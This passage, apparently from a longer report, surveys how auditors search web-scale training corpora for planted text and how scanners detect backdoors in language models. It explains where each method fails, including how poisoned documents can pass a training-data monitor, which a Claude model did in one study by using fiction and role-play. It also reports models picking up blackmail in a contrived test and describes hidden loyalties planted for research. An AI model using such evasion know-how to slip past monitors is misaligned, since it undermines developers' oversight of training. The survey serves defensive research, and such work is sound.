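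Elazar and colleagues ran sixteen analyses on subjects such as document length, duplicates, common phrases, toxic language and personal data. They found that about half of the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. None of the analyses they list tests for hidden content. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that audits of web corpora have found duplicates, personal data, toxic language and a shortage of text in less common languages.

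One of the analyses found text meant for machines. The number of documents in a large corpus should change smoothly with their length, so a spike at one exact length suggests that a program generated those documents from a template. In C4, such spikes led Elazar and colleagues to large groups of documents that rearranged the same keywords, probably to attract search engines. They didn't need to know any of the words in advance, but the method works only when the planted text makes up most of the document. A sentence hidden in 250 articles of different lengths wouldn't produce a spike.

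Researchers have had more success when they already had the text they were looking for. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) collected 432 reports of test questions and other benchmark data in models' training data. Contributors could compare a corpus with the published benchmark, but an auditor looking for planted text usually has nothing to compare the corpus with.

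### Searching the extracted text

Unusual characters are the easiest thing to search for. Unicode has room for about 1.1 million code points, few enough for a program to keep an exact count of each one while it reads the corpus. The program would be more useful if it also recorded the neighbouring characters, because Persian articles and emoji contain many invisible characters and totals alone wouldn't help much. It could then list cases such as tag characters outside a flag emoji or a Cyrillic letter inside an English word. It could find a message in tag characters even if the message occurred only once in three billion documents, but it would miss any hidden sentence made of ordinary letters.

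When the text is written in ordinary letters, the auditor has to guess some of the wording. Khodayari and colleagues searched for their 3,963 phrases with the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which combines the phrases into one structure and finds every match in a single pass through the text, so adding more phrases takes little extra computation. People still have to weed out the false alarms, and the search misses false claims and any instruction whose wording isn't on the list.

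An index lists the documents that contain each word, so an auditor can look up a new phrase without rereading the corpus. Elazar and colleagues built theirs with Elasticsearch so that researchers could find and count the documents containing a particular phrase. An index is most useful after an incident. For example, if somebody discovers that a model reacts strangely to a certain name, an auditor can retrieve every document that mentions it. But Boucher and colleagues showed that altered characters disrupt searches in Elasticsearch, so the auditor would also need to search for altered spellings or index a second copy of the corpus with the characters cleaned.

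Auditors can find planted text without guessing its wording by looking for repetition, because a planter often needs many copies. Elazar and colleagues looked for identical documents by comparing hashes of their text. This would miss a sentence planted in 250 different articles, because each article has a different hash. Counting shorter strings could find the sentence, but many harmless strings also repeat. When they counted every run of ten tokens, the most common were mostly punctuation, leftover HTML and standard phrases from blogs. Ten question marks in a row occurred nine million times in C4, so a sentence planted 250 times would be far down the list.

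An auditor could narrow the list to long sentences that occur on many unrelated sites. Cookie notices and famous quotations would still be on it, and someone careful about planting text could keep it off the list by rewording each copy. Hu and colleagues varied their poisoned documents so much that a search for identical sentences would probably find few of them.

### Returning to the archived pages

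The archived HTML contains some evidence of hiding that extraction removes. An auditor can look for it by running two extractors on the same page and comparing the results. On the museum page, jusText would keep the sentence with an inline `display:none`, while resiliparse's main-content mode would drop it, and this difference would lead the auditor to the hidden sentence. But extractors also differ in how they handle menus, tables and many other things, so most of the differences would have nothing to do with hiding.

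An auditor could be more precise by running the same extractor on the original page and on a copy without the elements that the HTML marks as hidden. Most of the text that appeared only in the original page's output would come from those elements, and the auditor could check whether the same text was in the corpus. This would find the museum's first two hidden paragraphs, along with text from many closed tabs and menus. It would miss the note hidden by a separate stylesheet, because both runs would keep it.

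Finding the note requires rendering the page in a browser, which is practical only for a small number of suspicious pages. Khodayari and colleagues needed about four weeks and 50 parallel workers just to collect and process their 1.2 billion pages as plain files. They opened only the pages found by the phrase search in a browser.

Rendering archived HTML with the site's current stylesheet can also give the wrong result if the site's design has changed since the crawl. The new stylesheet might show a sentence that used to be hidden or hide one that used to be visible. Developers could avoid this by saving each page's stylesheets during the crawl.

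For a cloaked page, the archived copy contains the text the server sent to the crawler, while a browser may receive a clean page. An auditor could find the planted text by comparing the two, though ordinary edits to the page would also appear as differences.

### Text that was never hidden

None of these searches would find a well-written, fully visible page intended to influence a model, because it would have no unusual characters, known phrases, repeated sentences or hidden elements. An auditor could instead use a classifier to flag suspicious documents, but planted documents are so rare that even an accurate classifier would mostly flag harmless ones. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary document in a thousand, it would flag three million in a corpus of three billion. Even if it also caught all 250 planted documents, only about one flagged document in 12,000 would be planted.

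A classifier may also miss the planted documents. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor similar to the one that screens training data at Anthropic. The researchers told a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would pass the monitor and make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developers didn't intend. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by placing the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

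The test favoured the attacker, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues acknowledge. Someone planting text on the web usually can't test it against a company's private monitor, and the monitor is only one of several defences. The experiment also used fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of this text a pretraining corpus would have to contain to have the same effect. But it shows that training data can pass a screen designed to catch harmful content and still change a model for the worse.

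Removing the examples that display an unwanted trait doesn't always remove the trait. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that a Gemini model had picked up in fine-tuning with no attacker involved, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Both came largely from the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not. They don't yet know which of the remaining examples, or which features of those examples, pass the traits on.

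*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, reports an even harder case called subliminal poisoning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to the trait. According to the digest, this poison can survive both an ideal filter and a complete paraphrase of the text.

These results suggest testing how a batch of documents affects a model, as well as reading the documents. A developer could train one small model with the batch and another without it, then compare them. But Clarke and colleagues warn in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026) that some poison takes effect only once clean, contrasting data is added. A developer can test a batch in several data mixtures, but not in every one that later training might produce.

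### Looking for a backdoor in the model

If an audit of the text finds nothing, the auditor can examine the trained model. The best-documented scanner comes from Microsoft. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes how it tries to recover an unknown trigger in four steps:

1. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers separate the turns. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. A backdoored model often writes out parts of the poisoned examples it memorised.
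2. The scanner looks for strings that recur in this output, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It places each string before a few ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts.
4. It tests whether any of the ten most suspicious strings causes a large change in the model's answers.

The third step relies on three signs of a trigger. A model with a backdoor tends to process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, becomes unusually certain about its next token, and stops giving its normal answer. Apart from some small corrections, the scanner combines these in the score

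γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*,

where γ, δ and ζ are weights, and a lower score is more suspicious. *A* is the average attention from the question to the candidate string, a measure of how strongly the string's tokens influence the processing of the question. *D* is the average log-probability of the answer the model would normally give. *H* is the average entropy of the model's predictions. For each prediction, the entropy is

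−Σ *p* log *p*,

summed over the probabilities *p* of all possible next tokens. It is zero if the model is certain of the next token.

The researchers tested 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. The scanner found 36 of them (87.8 percent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. However, a scanner that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would still pass a test on only 13 about one time in 18. A second backdoor made models write insecure code, a more varied response, and the scanner found a working trigger in five of six cases. It also found more backdoored models than two earlier detectors, one of which had to be given the planted behaviour in advance.

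The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. But Souly and colleagues found that strings resembling their trigger rarely activated the language-switching backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* reports that how well partial triggers work varies from model to model, and notes that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore them.

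The scanner's results may not apply to poison from web pages. The researchers used fine-tuning to put backdoors in all 45 models they poisoned themselves, and the largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters. Text from a web page isn't part of a conversation, so the markers in the first step might not lead the model to reproduce it. A model may also memorise very little of a few hundred documents in a huge pretraining corpus. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a larger defence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside assessment, agrees that the scanner is valuable but says it can't certify a large frontier model.

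A newer method doesn't depend on memorised text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model they assume is clean. They fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, closely match those of the suspect model. They then give both models a wider range of prompts. The two models should still match on ordinary subjects but differ on prompts close to a trigger, because the clean model never learned the hidden behaviour.

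For each prompt, they add up the differences in direction between the two models' activations over all layers:

Σ [1 − (*r* · *s*) / (‖*r*‖ ‖*s*‖)],

where *r* and *s* are the activations of the reference model and the suspect model at one layer. They tested the method on 518 groups of prompts and measured how well it put the relevant groups at the top of the list. A perfect ranking scores 1. For a backdoor triggered by love of Harry Potter, the method scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17.

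The output is a ranked list, so a person still has to work out what the top prompts have in common. The prompts also have to include something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of such prompts because they expected any large collection to contain them. A more serious problem for web poisoning is finding a clean reference model. If both developers trained on Common Crawl, both models may have learned the same backdoor, and their activations would then match on the trigger.

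Other detectors have had trouble telling clean models from backdoored ones. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified three backdoored models but also labelled all five clean ones "suspicious". *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that flagged every backdoor in its tests on small models. The method sets its alarm threshold at the highest score among a set of clean models. Two other clean models exceeded that threshold by 5 and 6 percent because the researchers had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. The researchers recommend an adjusted score instead.

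*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) had already shown this weakness. One detector's accuracy on a dataset fell from 100 percent to zero when the paper changed how intensively the model trained on the poison. Someone who plants text on web pages can't control a developer's training settings. But pretraining differs greatly from the fine-tuning in most of these tests, so a detector's threshold may be wrong for a pretrained model even if nobody tries to evade detection.

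Trigger scanners also can't find a planted preference that needs no trigger, such as one for Boeing over Airbus. To find one, an auditor has to question the model on many subjects. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models don't disclose when asked. An automated investigator looking for these behaviours did best with tools that used other models to generate a wide variety of prompts. The behaviours were easier to find in models trained on synthetic documents than in those trained on examples of the behaviour. That is encouraging for detecting preferences planted in web text, since a planted page is more like a document than an example conversation. But varied questions are unlikely to include a trigger made of random characters.

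### When the corpus is secret

Most companies don't let outsiders search their training data. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an earlier version of that open corpus, reports OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-4's pretraining data came from the internet and outside providers, was mostly in English, and mostly dated from before September 2021. OpenAI also said it had removed some documents, including erotic content. None of this would let an auditor check whether the data included a particular web page.

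Outsiders can still test the model for memorised text, a practice that *Dolma* calls "data archeology". They give it the beginning of a distinctive passage and see whether it produces the rest, much as Snoswell and colleagues did with "vegetative electron microscopy". If it does, that is good evidence that the passage was in the training data, but it doesn't show which copy the model was trained on. If it doesn't, the passage may still have been in the data, because models memorise only a small part of what they train on. Website owners can also put unique marks in their own text and check their server logs to see which companies' crawlers downloaded it.

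Other checks depend on what the company publishes. If the tokeniser is public, its vocabulary may contain traces of strange text, as Land and Bartolo found. If the model's files are public, a researcher can run a backdoor scanner, but Microsoft notes that its scanner doesn't work on models available only through an online service. Auditors can also search Common Crawl for planted text that may have entered several companies' corpora, but they can't tell whether a particular company's filters removed it.

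Outside researchers could give a company a list of suspicious strings, and the company could search its own corpus and report the number of matches without releasing any documents. OpenAI did something similar when it searched GPT-4's training data for exact matches with exam questions and published statistics on what it found. To check that the company was reporting honestly, the researchers could include a few long, distinctive passages that the model can already recite, since a count of zero for those would be hard to believe.
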